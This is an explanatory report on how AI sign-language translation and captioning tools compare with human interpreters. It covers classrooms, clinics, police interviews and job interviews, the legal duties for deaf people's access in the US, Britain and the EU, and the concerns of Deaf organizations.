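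Bad working conditions also drive interpreters to quit. Anna Mancino, a Polish interpreter with eight years at LanguageLine, quit in 2025 after the birth of a first child, when the income had become too unstable. The Maryland office reports that sign language interpreters already list inconsistent schedules among the causes of burnout. If enough of them left, the 54 interpreter hours in the worked example could shrink to 34 even if no manager decided to cut them, and patients would be no better off than before.

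### Independence from interpreters, and dependence on the tool

Deaf people have good reasons to want some conversations without an interpreter. One participant in the global survey valued technology for "independence, autonomy, and critical support" when no interpreter is available. Interpreters also hear everything, and patients can't always choose who they get. Atkinson quotes a deaf person who asked for a female interpreter because of past abuse and was sent a man. When no interpreter comes, patients often have to bring a relative, who then learns the diagnosis too, whereas a message dictated to a phone needs no third person.

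Independence also matters where nobody would supply an interpreter. Atkinson told Parliament that deaf people in Britain have no right to one at a funeral or for a chat with the neighbors. A tool that handled the chat would help a signer without replacing an interpreter. Its use at a funeral is less certain, since formal personal events were among the settings where the Americans in the 2023 survey least wanted software.

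A person who stops depending on interpreters may start to depend on a company. In the 2023 survey, 29 of the 32 participants had concerns about data privacy. Interpreters have a professional duty of confidentiality, while Google's feature sends the signer's movements to Google's servers. The user also needs a supported phone and a working connection, and has no say if the company changes the model or withdraws the feature. NUBSLI raises a similar objection to the interpreting business in *Who owns our access?*, which argues that BSL interpreting is essential public infrastructure and that public services increasingly buy it from large agencies that work through remote platforms. Deaf people can therefore depend on vendors even when the interpreter is human.

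The tools also depend on written English. With sign-to-text, signers don't have to write it, but they still have to read the translation and the captions. Civil Beat notes that English idioms and words with several meanings can make handwritten notes risky in high-stakes settings, and captions contain the same idioms. AI avatars that sign could remove this obstacle, but Atkinson told Parliament in September 2025 that they were not yet good enough to use, even if they looked convincing to hearing people.

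Some deaf people also fear that the tools will change how hearing people behave. One participant in the global survey expected hearing people to become less willing to accommodate signers because they would think "there's an app for that". Others worried that fewer hearing people would learn to sign. Atkinson compared the tools to the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented while trying to help deaf people but which shut them out of much of ordinary life for decades. The comparison is a warning rather than a prediction, since sign-to-text works for signers from the start, unlike the telephone.

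Much of the disagreement goes away if the deaf person decides when to use the tool. Atkinson asked Parliament to ensure that nobody has to use technology they don't want and that the government doesn't bring in AI just to cut costs. Gerlis wants hospitals to ask each patient what works best. But deaf people only have a choice if they can get an interpreter when they turn the tool down, and the shortages and booking systems that made the tool attractive can make that difficult.

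Atkinson also quotes a deaf BSL user who can't discuss medicines with a pharmacist because they don't understand the written English answers. A phone that translated BSL into text would let this customer ask whether two drugs are safe together, but the answer would still be in English. The customer proposed an app that connects to a human interpreter.

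## What happens when errors are trusted in schools and universities?

A deaf biology student is unlikely to spot a wrong term in lecture captions, because she is still learning the subject and the error looks like one more new word. A deaf customer at a pharmacy usually knows which drugs she takes, so she has a better chance of noticing a wrong name.

### Why classrooms are difficult

Lecturers keep introducing technical terms, which speech recognition often replaces with more common words. Signing these terms is also difficult because ASL has no standard signs for many scientific concepts. For example, one person may fingerspell "photosynthesis" and another may sign it as SUN+EXCHANGE, according to Gallaudet University's *Where Gallaudet Stands at the Intersection of Sign Language and Artificial Intelligence*. The university's BRIDGE project is developing augmented-reality goggles that would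 recognize a scientific term and explain it with captions or a signing avatar.

In mathematics, interpreters often spell out a term or agree on a sign for it with the student beforehand, according to *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions* (Pavani and Leonetti, 2026), a review of research on deaf learners. A sign they agreed on last week won't be in any program's training data.

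A deaf student also has to look away from a diagram to read captions or watch an interpreter. In a laboratory, looking away can be dangerous. Mathew and Peiris (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Augmented Reality to Support Communication Access*, note that students at a fume hood have to watch the equipment, and that the hood's noise makes hearing devices useless.

Mathew and Peiris built a mock laboratory at the Rochester Institute of Technology, with the instructor's desk several meters behind the student. Twelve deaf students did practical tasks there, six with ASL interpreting and six with live captions. Each student tried the service in person, by remote link and through smart glasses that showed the interpreter or the text in front of the work. The glasses showed promise for managing attention, but participants mentioned tired eyes and poor compatibility with their hearing devices.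 Trained people did all the interpreting and captioning, so the study is about where to display a translation and gives no evidence on whether software could produce one.

Lectures are also long, so interpreters usually work in teams and swap every 15 to 20 minutes. Software has the advantage of not tiring, but the student still has to read at the lecturer's pace. At 150 words a minute, a 50-minute lecture contains 7,500 words, or about 25 pages of a paperback. Even captions that are 99% accurate would get about 75 of those words wrong. In a seminar, caption delay matters too, because a classmate may have answered the teacher's question before the deaf student has finished reading it.

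### One wrong word, from the lecture to the exam

Suppose a lecturer says, "A cell in a hypotonic solution takes in water and swells," and the caption reads "hypertonic" instead. The two words differ in one unstressed syllable. A hypotonic solution is less concentrated than the cell, while a hypertonic solution is more concentrated and causes the cell to lose water and shrink.

| Stage | What the student does | Why nobody corrects the error |
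|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Reads that a cell swells in a hypertonic solution | She has never seen either word, and her hearing classmates heard the right one |
| Notes | Copies the sentence and saves the transcript | Her notes agree with the transcript |
| Revision | Learns the sentence by heart, then finds the opposite in the textbook | She may think that she has misread the textbook |
| Exam | Writes that a red blood cell shrinks in a hypotonic solution | The examiner sees a mix-up that hearing students make too |

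Hearing students also confuse these words, so the lecturer has no reason to suspect the captions, and next year's students may get the same error.

The student's chance of finding the mistake depends on its cause. Suppose the lecturer says "hypotonic" twelve times. If the software gets the word wrong at random 20% of the time, two or three of the twelve will be wrong, and a careful student may notice that her transcript is inconsistent. If the lecturer's accent makes the software write "hypertonic" every time, the transcript is consistent and looks reliable.

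An interpreter can also confuse the two words, but signing leaves no transcript to revise from. Pavani and Leonetti count saved captions as an advantage because students can use them to review content and terminology, but saved captions also preserve mistakes. A lecturer could prevent this one by writing both words on the board, or by correcting the technical terms in the transcript before students revise from it.

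### When a student answers in sign

Suppose the lecturer then asks what happens to the cell, and the student answers in ASL through a sign-to-text program. She forms a round shape with her hands and moves them outward to show the cell swelling. Google DeepMind says SL2T still sometimes gets depictions like this wrong, so the English might be only "The cell is in the water", and the lecturer would mark a complete answer as incomplete. If the student also fingerspelled "hypotonic" quickly and the program wrote "hypertonic", her correct answer would become a false statement in good English.

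The error could also go in her favor. When signing is unclear, a program may rely on the words that usually come next, and "swells" is the usual word for what a cell does in a hypotonic solution. If she has misunderstood the lecture and signs that the cell shrinks, the program might still write "swells". She would get the mark, and the lecturer would not find out that she needs help. How often either error happens in class is unknown.

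Letting students approve the English before the lecturer sees it would help those who read English well. For the others, a biology question would partly test their English. In an English course, the teacher would be grading writing that was partly the program's. For graded work, it would be safer to keep a video of the signed answer and have a fluent signer mark it. Glenn reports that the Google tool is only for low-stakes communication, which seems to exclude exams.

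### What deaf students learn from captions and interpreters

Pavani and Leonetti looked for experiments that tested whether deaf students learn more from captions and signing together than from one of them alone. They screened 512 records and found four articles that qualified, published between 2004 and 2022. These are the experiments that compared a combination with a single service:

| Deaf participants | What they watched | Result |
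|---|---|---|
| 25 adolescents, average age 12 | Stories in print, with or without pictures and signing | They retold the stories better when there were pictures |
| 95 university students | Recorded lectures with condensed live text, an interpreter or both | Text alone gave the best scores |
| 15 secondary students | Lectures with condensed live text, a lecturer who signed, or both | No clear difference |
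| 28 secondary students | Videos with one service or both | No reliable difference |
| 62 adolescents and adults | A teaching video with an interpreter, with or without captions | Better scores with captions |
| 54 university students | Video tutorials with captions, signing or both | Both together gave the worst scores |

Pavani and Leonetti conclude that the evidence is too limited to show whether students should have both captions and signing. In an experiment with 54 students, reported in *Effect of video tutorial delivery method on D/HH students' content comprehension*, captions were the best single service for teaching facts about digital technology, but students learned a procedure better with signing alone.

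Participants in these experiments knew sign language, could read well enough to follow the captions, and watched videos instead of attending live classes. Students who struggle with English might have done worse with captions. In an experiment that didn't meet the review's criteria, better readers remembered more of the lecture.

The results for the groups of 95, 15 and 28 students come from *Benefits of Sign Language Interpreting and Text Alternatives* (Marschark, Leigh and colleagues, 2006), which reported four experiments and found no general advantage for either interpreting or live text. A comparison with an earlier study points to the limits of translation. Deaf students who watched lectures with an interpreter averaged 53% on a multiple-choice test. In the earlier study, professional interpreters who watched the same lectures in sign, without sound, scored 90%, while interpreters who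 had not seen the lectures scored 57%.

The signing therefore conveyed the content well enough for someone with the interpreters' knowledge and language skills. Marschark and colleagues suggest that the students had difficulty partly because hearing teachers had organized the lectures for hearing students. If so, deaf students would still learn less than hearing students from a perfect translation, and universities would need to consider more than a tool's accuracy.

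Students' own judgments of how much they understand are a poor substitute for a test. Marschark and colleagues describe a game of Trivial Pursuit in which pairs of strong ASL users could repeat a one-sentence question only 63% of the time, immediately after seeing it. They also report that deaf students tend to overestimate how much signing they understand. Other students misjudge their learning too. In *Correcting automatically generated closed captions for online learning materials*, students believed that corrected captions on recorded lectures helped them learn, but the corrections did not improve their results. That lack of improvement should not be assumed for deaf students, who can't fall back on the sound.

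Research on deaf students and captions has mostly concerned text from human captioners or prepared captions. Alsalamah (2020), in *Using Captioning Services With Deaf and Hard of Hearing Students*, reviewed work from 1989 to 2019 and found better performance with captions in five of seven studies. More recent work has tried to improve automatic captions:

- Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, had 75 people without professional training correct automatic captions as they appeared. They also ran focus groups with 25 deaf and hard of hearing people. The corrections could raise accuracy to a level that deaf users rated positively for understandability.
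- Ubur, Rho and Gracanin (2026), in *Adaptive Captioning with Emotional Cues*, added signs of the speaker's emotion to captions. Some of their designs improved comprehension scores over plain captions. The 24 participants included learners with conditions such as ADHD as well as deaf and hard of hearing learners, so the gain for deaf students alone is uncertain.

Neither study shows how much learning deaf students lose when they use uncorrected automatic captions. To measure that, researchers could give students the same lecture with automatic, corrected and human captions, then test them a week later on the technical terms as well as the general content.

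The evidence from teaching is weaker still for generated signing. An academic reports in Times Higher Education that captions and 3D avatars improved deaf students' comprehension by 85% at their university. But the lecturers had also changed the layout of their slides, so the figure doesn't isolate the avatars' effect. *Kenyan Startup Makes Robotic Hands That Translate Teacher's Voice into Signs* (Corbley, 2026) describes hands built by the company ZeroBionic for deaf students whose teachers don't sign. Hands alone can't produce the grammar that signers express with the face and head. No published trial seems to have measured what deaf pupils learned over a whole course from either sign-to-text or generated signing.

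### Language deprivation

Unlike university students, many young deaf children are still acquiring a first language, and the adults who sign to them at school may be their main source of it. Gale and Martin (2026), in *Deaf children's early sign language access*, define language deprivation as having too little access to the surrounding languages to acquire a first language on a typical timeline. They write that language deprivation still causes deaf children to arrive at kindergarten with delays, and that early intervention could prevent this.

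Language deprivation comes from the child's surroundings, not from deafness itself. Children who learn ASL from birth from deaf parents reach the same language milestones as hearing children who learn to speak. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* links late exposure to weaker early number skills, and cites research in which cognitive development was affected by when children learned a first language but not by whether it was signed or spoken. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* lists problems with working memory, planning and reading among deaf children who were not taught to sign. Much of this evidence is correlational.

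Most deaf children have hearing parents, and only a minority of those parents choose to sign. Early signing can still work in these families. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* describes a study of deaf children with hearing parents. Those who had seen ASL by the age of six months had vocabularies on a par with the control group's.

Automatic captions can't give a deaf child a first language, because a four-year-old can't read them and a child who doesn't yet know English has little to connect the words to. Sign-to-text tools turn the child's signing into English for an adult, but they don't show the child any signing. A parent or teacher who relied on them might feel less need to learn to sign.

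Generated signing would at least show the child signs, but children learn language through exchanges with someone who responds. In *A comparative study of how teachers communicate in deaf education classrooms*, Holcomb, Dostal and Wolbers (2025) observed four teachers with nine deaf pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were not proficient in any language, signed or spoken, probably because of language deprivation. The teachers who used ASL responded more to what pupils said and had more ways of repairing misunderstandings, and their pupils understood them better. A small study of this kind can't separate the effect of ASL from the teachers' individual skill. Still, a figure that signs a teacher's words without taking account of the child's replies can't respond to the child or repair misunderstandings. If its grammar is wrong, a child with no other model may learn the mistakes.

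Human interpreters are not always good models either. According to Pavani and Leonetti, about 60% of the American interpreters who took a test designed for classroom interpreting lacked the skills to give deaf students full access. A school with a weak interpreter needs a better one, or a teacher who signs. Replacing the interpreter with captions would leave a young child with even less language to learn from.

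### The missing tests on children

Google DeepMind reportedly neither trained nor tested SL2T on signers under 18. The company says it trained the model on signers with different levels of proficiency, but its announcement doesn't mention signers' ages. The published benchmark score doesn't show how well the model works for children, because all five signers in that test were certified interpreters.

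A program trained on adults may misread young signers, who have smaller hands and simplify difficult handshapes much as hearing toddlers simplify difficult sounds. A child with language deprivation may mix a few ASL signs with gestures that only the family understands. If a program turned this into a fluent English sentence, the teacher might not realize how little language the child had. Garbled output could be more useful, because it might prompt the teacher to ask for an assessment.

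A test for schools would need children of different ages, including some with delayed language, and assessors who know how children sign. Until someone publishes one, schools have no figure for how often the tool misinterprets their pupils. Schenck reported in December that the feature is no longer limited to the Pixel 11, which makes the need for a test more practical because older pupils may bring the tool to class on their own phones.

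### Where the tools can help

Much of student life takes place without an interpreter. A study group may decide at nine in the evening to meet at ten, or a student may want to ask a lecturer one question after class. In these situations, captions and sign-to-text mostly replace typing or not communicating at all. Mistakes are also easier to catch in a study group than in an exam, because members can compare notes, point at the textbook and ask again.

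Classmates could also correct the captions as they appear, as volunteers did in Kuhn and colleagues' study. The deaf people in the focus groups valued this human effort highly. In a lecture, it would work best if the correctors knew the subject, since someone who doesn't know the word "hypotonic" is unlikely to correct a caption that gets it wrong.

Some AI tools tutor students instead of translating live conversation. At the National Technical Institute for the Deaf in Rochester, the lecturer Erin Finton is introducing the Grammar Laboratory, an AI tutor that helps students move between ASL and English, according to WXXI News' *AI Tool Designed at NTID Provides Tutoring in ASL and English Literacy* (2026). Finton based it on a curriculum developed over 15 years. Students can check an explanation with a teacher the next day, but they first have to suspect that it is wrong.

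The ethical framework from the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) lists education among the critical settings where AI should complement interpreters and never undermine them. At a university, that could mean an interpreter for lectures, seminars and oral exams, a corrected transcript for revision, and a phone app for conversations in the corridor.

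## Can a tool replace an interpreter in a clinic, a court or a workplace?

A surgeon, a detective or a hiring manager may have to make a decision about a deaf person based on a translation they can't check. The law mostly holds the hospital, police force or employer responsible for whether the two sides understood each other, however the conversation was translated.

### Consent to surgery

Suppose a surgeon plans to remove a cyst from a deaf patient's ovary and wants permission to take out the whole ovary if it looks cancerous. The patient reads this in captions. She signs that the surgeon may remove the cyst, then signs REMOVE OVARY while shaking her head. If the sign-to-text program misses the headshake, the surgeon reads that she agrees to both. The surgeon could then remove the ovary while the patient is under anesthetic and can't object, and the removal is permanent.

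The usual checks before surgery may not catch a translation error. A deaf patient's signature on an English consent form shows that she agreed to something, but not what she understood. The surgeon can ask her to describe the operation in her own words, but the same program translates her answer. If she says in sign language that the surgeon will take out only the cyst and the program leaves out "only", the translation won't contradict what the surgeon already believes.

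American hospitals can face legal claims if they treat deaf patients without a working interpreter. In *Liese v. Indian River County Hospital District* (2012), a Florida hospital had removed a deaf woman's gallbladder after its staff communicated with her through lip-reading, notes and gestures. A federal appeals court ruled that her claim could go ahead. In *Silva v. Baptist Health South Florida* (2017), two deaf patients complained that a hospital group's video interpreting equipment often failed. The same court held that it was enough if the failures had impaired the exchange of medically relevant information, and that the patients did not have to prove a wrong diagnosis or treatment had followed. By that standard, a hospital that relied on a poor translation program could break the law even if the operation went well.

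None of these cases involved AI, and nobody seems to have published a test of sign-to-text in consent discussions. The closest figures are for translation between spoken languages. Feinberg and colleagues found clinically significant errors in a third of the passages that an app translated, but they tested doctors' speech, not patients' answers.

If the patient comes to harm, she can bring a malpractice claim, and she can complain under disability law that the hospital did not communicate with her effectively. Under federal law, the disability claim may bring her little money if she went through surgery frightened and confused but was not physically injured. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled that Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, could not recover damages for emotional distress under the federal laws that govern health providers with government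 funding. She had asked a physical therapy clinic for an ASL interpreter, and the clinic offered notes, lip-reading and gestures instead.

### A police interview

A witness or suspect has to describe events in detail, and ASL expresses some of those details very differently from English. Signers can show who did what to whom by moving a verb from one point in space to another. "He gave me the bag" and "I gave him the bag" use the same sign, moved in opposite directions. If a program gets the direction wrong, its text will identify the person who received stolen goods as the one who handed them over. SL2T's known weaknesses include classifiers and verbs without a clear tense. These matter more here than in a text message, because a witness may use classifiers to show how two cars collided.

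When a tool translates a deaf person's signing in a police interview, the detective uses the translation to choose the next question. Prosecutors, judges and jurors may later read the same English text without ever seeing the signing. A lawyer can correct a mistake only if the signing was recorded. Google DeepMind's feature doesn't need to keep the video. That protects the privacy of a user who is writing a message, but the police and the defense would have nothing to check the English against unless the police filmed the interview separately.

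Stephen Brodie, a deaf man in Texas, confessed in the early 1990s to a sexual assault on a child after about 18 hours of questioning, part of it without an interpreter. A judge cleared him in 2010. The lack of an interpreter may not have been the only cause of the false confession, since long interrogations produce them from hearing people too. But the case shows how long an error can last once it is part of a confession. Even when a court throws out a statement, the suspect may already have spent months or years in prison.

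American police also have to warn suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. If the warning appears only in captions, a suspect who reads English poorly may agree to talk without understanding their rights. The same problem arises with other agencies, and in January 2026 the National Association of the Deaf published advice on deaf people's right to effective communication with US immigration officers.

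Nobody seems to have published a test of sign-to-text tools in police interviews either. Researchers could role-play interviews about invented events, so that they know the right answers, and measure how often a tool mixes up who did what.

### A job interview

In a job interview, an error too small to count as critical can still lose the applicant the job. "I managed a team of six" might become "I was on a team of six", which is true but makes her sound less experienced. Clumsy English in the output may make her seem less able, and the delay before the text appears can look like hesitation.

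The employer then hires somebody else. Applicants rarely see the interviewers' notes, so she has no way to find the wrong sentence, and a correction would come too late to win her the job. The employer is responsible for giving her a fair interview, but she would have to show that it had not.

In *EEOC v. UPS Supply Chain Solutions* (2010), a deaf accounting clerk who read English with difficulty asked for an interpreter at staff meetings, but the company often supplied written notes and summaries instead. A federal appeals court held that an employer can choose between effective accommodations, but can't meet its duty with one it knows, or should know, doesn't work. The same reasoning would apply to captions, which are also written English.

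There is also no published evidence about sign-to-text in hiring. Researchers could show managers the same signed answers, translated by either an interpreter or software, and compare the ratings.

### The legal test in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers all three settings under different parts. Title I requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations. Title II covers state and local bodies such as police forces, state courts and public hospitals. Title III covers businesses open to the public, including private clinics and law offices. Federal agencies have added rules for the organizations they fund, including medical providers, according to a legal brief from ADA Great Lakes.

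Under Titles II and III, the test is whether communication is effective. The National Association of the Deaf's *Health Care Providers* (2020) explains that this means the provider could communicate with the patient "as thoroughly and effectively" as with a hearing person. The association's *Parole and Probation* (2020) applies the same comparison to the police. Its *Law Offices* (2020) applies it to lawyers and warns them not to assume that what worked for one deaf client will work for another. In court, federal judges have applied the duty to deaf lawyers and spectators as well as defendants and witnesses, according to a letter the association wrote for use with courts.

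The law allows aids other than interpreters. The Disability Law Center's *Effective Communication for the Deaf and People who are Hard-of-Hearing* quotes the ADA's definition of suitable aids, which includes interpreters "or other effective methods" of making speech available to deaf people. Captions fit this wording directly. Sign-to-text tools convey information in the other direction, but the definition also covers similar services. A deaf person could therefore lawfully use a phone to ask a court clerk where to pay a fine. Using the phone for a guilty plea would be much harder to justify, because regulators judge an aid by the length, complexity and context of the conversation.

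When a conversation calls for an interpreter, the interpreter must be "qualified". Corada's *Providing Qualified Interpreters and Qualified Readers* explains that an interpreter with the right skills doesn't need a certificate. But a qualified interpreter has to work in both directions, so a hospital using software would need generated signing as well as sign-to-text. The supplier would have to show that the combination was accurate and could handle the necessary technical vocabulary. The regulations also describe the interpreter as a person, so a hospital would probably fail if it argued that an app qualified.

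### Whose choice counts

Public bodies must give "primary consideration" to the aid the deaf person asks for, according to Justice Department commentary reprinted on Corada. A police force that wants to use something else, for example, has to show that it would be equally effective or that the requested aid would be an undue burden. Accessibility Online's *Effective Communication* says the same principle applies to health care under the Affordable Care Act. A private business outside health care, such as a law firm, should consult the client but can make the final choice, as long as the result is effective.

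So if a patient asks for an interpreter and the hospital offers a tool on a phone instead, the hospital has to justify that choice. It would have little evidence to do so, because there are no published results from clinics. The principle also supports a deaf person who prefers the tool, for privacy or any other reason.

That choice is free only if the patient knows that an interpreter was available. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, health-care rules for people with limited English require a patient who wants to do without a professional interpreter to make the request in private, through a qualified interpreter and without an accompanying adult in the room. A hospital could do the same for signers through a short video call with an interpreter before anyone opens an app.

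### What the video interpreting rules cover

The ADA's standards for video remote interpreting have applied since 2011. The final rule for businesses, as Casemine reproduces it, prohibits lag, blur and "irregular pauses in communication". Corada's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* shows that the Justice Department first proposed that the patient's head, arms and hands should be clearly visible whatever the position of the body, which matters for someone lying in a hospital bed.

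In commentary on Corada, the department explains that video interpreting satisfies a business's duties only if it produces effective communication, so meeting these technical standards isn't enough. A business would still fall short if the picture were clear but the interpreter didn't understand the patient.

Only some of the standards can be applied to sign-to-text tools. A hospital could check that the phone's camera shows the patient's hands and that the text appears without long pauses. But the standards set no limit on translation errors, because they were written for services that use a qualified human interpreter. No equivalent rule sets how accurate a program must be, which signers its developer must test it on, or when staff must stop using it. Until regulators write one, each hospital or court has to apply the general test of effective communication.

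### The health-care rule on machine translation

American health-care rules cover machine translation, but in a section about people with limited English. When a provider uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. CustomsMobile, which tracks federal regulations, carried this wording in February 2026. The section, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, was still in the eCFR, the online federal code, on July 20.

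The rule is stricter for live conversations. When a patient with limited English needs interpretation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter, so an app can't simply replace one.

Deaf patients normally come under separate disability provisions, which require effective communication but don't mention machine translation. The rule on machine translation is also written for documents, since Slator quotes the US health department describing the technology as "text based". A hospital that uses sign-to-text therefore has no explicit duty to have a human check the output. It still has to show that the patient and staff understood each other, so the absence of that duty doesn't make the practice lawful.

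Some deaf people may be able to rely on both sets of rules. A language access plan from an office of the health department (HHS, 2024) reminds staff that deaf people may not use ASL and may have limited English. An immigrant who signs Mexican Sign Language and reads Spanish is one example.

Extending the review requirement to signers would work for prepared material such as discharge instructions, where a Deaf translator could check a signing avatar's version before any patient sees it. It would not work for live conversation, because anyone who could check the ASL against the English in real time could interpret the conversation instead.

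### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 requires employers, public bodies and service providers in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include paying for an interpreter. The British test is whether the organization did what was reasonable, rather than whether communication was effective, as in American law. Cost and availability therefore count for more in Britain. A clinic could argue that an app was the best it could reasonably offer at short notice, but that argument would be weaker for an appointment booked a month earlier.

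In 2021, the High Court of England and Wales ruled that the government had discriminated against Kate Rowley, a deaf user of British Sign Language, by holding two televised Covid briefings without an interpreter. The broadcasts had subtitles, but Rowley could not follow them well enough.

The BSL Act 2022 recognizes British Sign Language as a language of England, Wales and Scotland. It requires the government to report on how departments promote and use BSL, but gives individual signers no new right to an interpreter. When a member of the UK Parliament asked Atkinson in September 2025 whether this was a weakness, Atkinson called the Act a vital step but said that gaps in access and weak enforcement remained. Deaf people can't use BSL to make complaints or bring legal challenges, so a signer who gets a bad translation has to complain in written English.

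Northern Ireland has its own equality law. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Report on the Sign Language Bill* describes a bill, introduced in February 2025, that would recognize British and Irish Sign Language and require listed organizations to take reasonable steps to make information accessible to signers.

### The European Union

No single EU law determines whether an AI tool may replace an interpreter. A 2010 directive on interpretation and translation (2010/64/EU) applies to police interviews and criminal trials. It covers people with hearing impairments, requires interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and lets suspects complain about its quality. A directive from 2000 requires employers to make reasonable accommodation. Access to an interpreter in a hospital depends mostly on national law.

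| Setting | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to surgery | Effective communication, with weight given to the patient's choice | Reasonable adjustments | Mostly national law |
| Police interview | Effective communication, with weight given to the suspect's choice | Reasonable adjustments, plus a police code that generally requires an interpreter | Interpretation good enough for fair proceedings |
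| Job interview | Reasonable accommodation, at employers with 15 or more employees | Reasonable adjustments, at employers of any size | Reasonable accommodation |

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their purpose, so the warning from Oncins about biometric data applies only to some products. The Act's high-risk list covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions, and a program that only translates does none of these things. The list also covers software that evaluates job candidates or assesses the reliability of evidence for the police. A sign-to-text program would probably fall outside the list unless it also scored a candidate's answers or assessed whether a witness was telling the truth.

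Even for systems on the list, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A new product liability directive may help injured patients sooner. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective translation program could claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient but not an applicant who lost out on a job.

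### The limits Google sets

Google's impact report, written with its AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, limits the current version of SL2T to low-stakes uses. According to Now Toronto, these include messages, web searches, notes and casual conversations, and Google says the tool should not replace qualified interpreters in high-stakes settings. Consent to surgery, a police interview and a job interview are clearly outside those limits.

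The limit is less visible to ordinary users. In Google's instructions for the feature, Yuan explains how to add it to the keyboard but doesn't mention any situations to avoid. A receptionist who hands a phone to a deaf patient may never have seen the impact report.

"Casual conversation" is also hard to define in a hospital. A nurse may ask whether the patient slept well, and the patient may answer that chest pain kept her awake. The stakes have changed within one reply, but nothing has prompted either of them to reconsider which tool to use. A hospital that allowed sign-to-text at the bedside would need a simple rule, such as calling an interpreter as soon as a symptom, a drug or a decision comes up.

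Google's limit is not a law, so a deaf person can still use the phone in a clinic. But a hospital that chose the tool for a consent discussion would have to argue that communication was effective even though the developer had advised against that use. The warning could also make it harder for an injured patient to hold Google responsible.

### What Deaf and interpreter organizations ask for

Most organizations that have taken positions on these tools don't oppose them. In a 2025 briefing on AI, the British Deaf Association wrote that the technology could bring rapid change, because society so often fails to translate vital information into British Sign Language. But it questioned whether the systems would understand regional signs, whether developers would study Black and ethnic minority signers as closely as white ones, and whether the output would be reliable enough for courtrooms and medical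 appointments.

The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) also thinks AI could improve accessibility. In its book on AI, which the company Signly sponsored, the EUD insists that nobody should develop AI for sign languages without Deaf people's input. Its ethical framework limits AI to a supporting role in critical settings.

In the United States, much of the work has come from the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force and the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, which reports to it. The advisory group surveyed people who use ASL interpreting services, and its *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* reports that respondents put nearly equal emphasis on the quality of the technology and the social side of interpreting. The group concluded that automated interpreting needs regulation. Its leaders include interpreters, who have an interest in limiting competition,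 but the emphasis on social matters came from the users.

*Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, argues against relying on occasional audits to keep AI interpreting systems safe, because spot checks and poor documentation miss systematic changes in who is at risk. For example, a company could pass an audit with young, fluent signers when the hospital's patients are older or learned ASL late. The objection is stronger when the company can change the software after the audit.

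The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) has focused on who would be responsible when something goes wrong. In slides for a Colorado legislative advisory board, it asks whether there are complaint channels, liability laws and accreditation for the technologies, and whether deaf communities know their choices and the possible consequences. Interpreters have a professional code, certification and a complaints procedure, which address most of these concerns. A patient can complain to a hospital about its sign-to-text tool, but there is no accreditation for the hospital to check before buying one.

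*BSL is not for sale*, a report from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy that the British Deaf Association also publishes, finds that British public services are buying AI systems for British Sign Language (BSL) without involving the Deaf community enough. It finds that these services treat BSL as a technical accessibility problem, not as a complete language. The report argues that buyers can reduce every harm it identifies by giving Deaf experts a real role in the decision.

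That claim is too strong for translation errors. A Deaf linguist can stop a hospital from buying a bad system, insist on a proper test and restrict where staff use it, but even a good system will sometimes miss a headshake. The researchers also argue that the BSL Act, the Equality Act and the public sector equality duty legally require Deaf involvement. The equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect disabled people, is the strongest basis for this argument. The BSL Act by itself mainly places reporting duties on the government.

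Procurement rules also don't cover free tools. A hospital that buys a signing avatar has to sign a contract, which an expert can review. When a doctor uses a free phone feature, there is no purchase, so no one reviews the decision.

### When no interpreter can come

The best argument for using a tool in these settings is that there may otherwise be no communication at all. Signapse's *The Right Interpreter for the Right Room* (2026) describes people in hospital consultations who face "no interpreter available, no accessible communication and no easy solution". Signapse sells generated signing, but the situation it describes is real, and a patient is better off conveying most of her symptoms than none.

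Often, though, an organization can avoid having to choose between an AI tool and nothing. An employer can hold the job interview next week, a surgeon can usually postpone a planned operation, and a hospital can try a video interpreter before an app. American law also limits how easily a public body can claim that it had no choice. Under regulations reproduced by ILRU, the head of the body or a deputy has to decide that a request would be an undue burden and give the reasons in writing. The body must still do whatever else it can "to the maximum extent possible". A phone app could be part of that effort, but it doesn't replace the written decision.

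Courts can also widen the supply of human interpreters. California's Court Interpreters Advisory Panel (2026) has been working on a strategy for bringing in generalist ASL interpreters. In earlier consultations, some people warned against moving too fast without clear rules, while others wanted to expand access. A generalist may not know legal vocabulary, but can ask for an explanation and tell the judge when something is unclear.

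Emergencies are different because waiting for an interpreter can be fatal. Suppose 100 deaf patients who take blood thinners arrive at emergency rooms with injuries before an interpreter is available. The staff first rely on notes and gestures, then on sign-to-text.

| What staff believe | With notes and gestures | With sign-to-text |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes blood thinners (correct) | 40 | 85 |
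| They don't know | 58 | 8 |
| The patient takes none (wrong) | 2 | 7 |

With the tool, staff learn the truth about 45 more patients than with notes, but they also form a false belief about 5 more. Staff who don't know whether a patient takes blood thinners will normally test the patient's blood or take precautions, which takes time. Staff who wrongly believe that the patient takes none may operate without doing either. If not knowing does 1 unit of harm and a false belief does *c* units, the total harm is 58 + 2*c* with notes and 8 + 7*c* with the tool. The tool is better only if *c* is less than 10.

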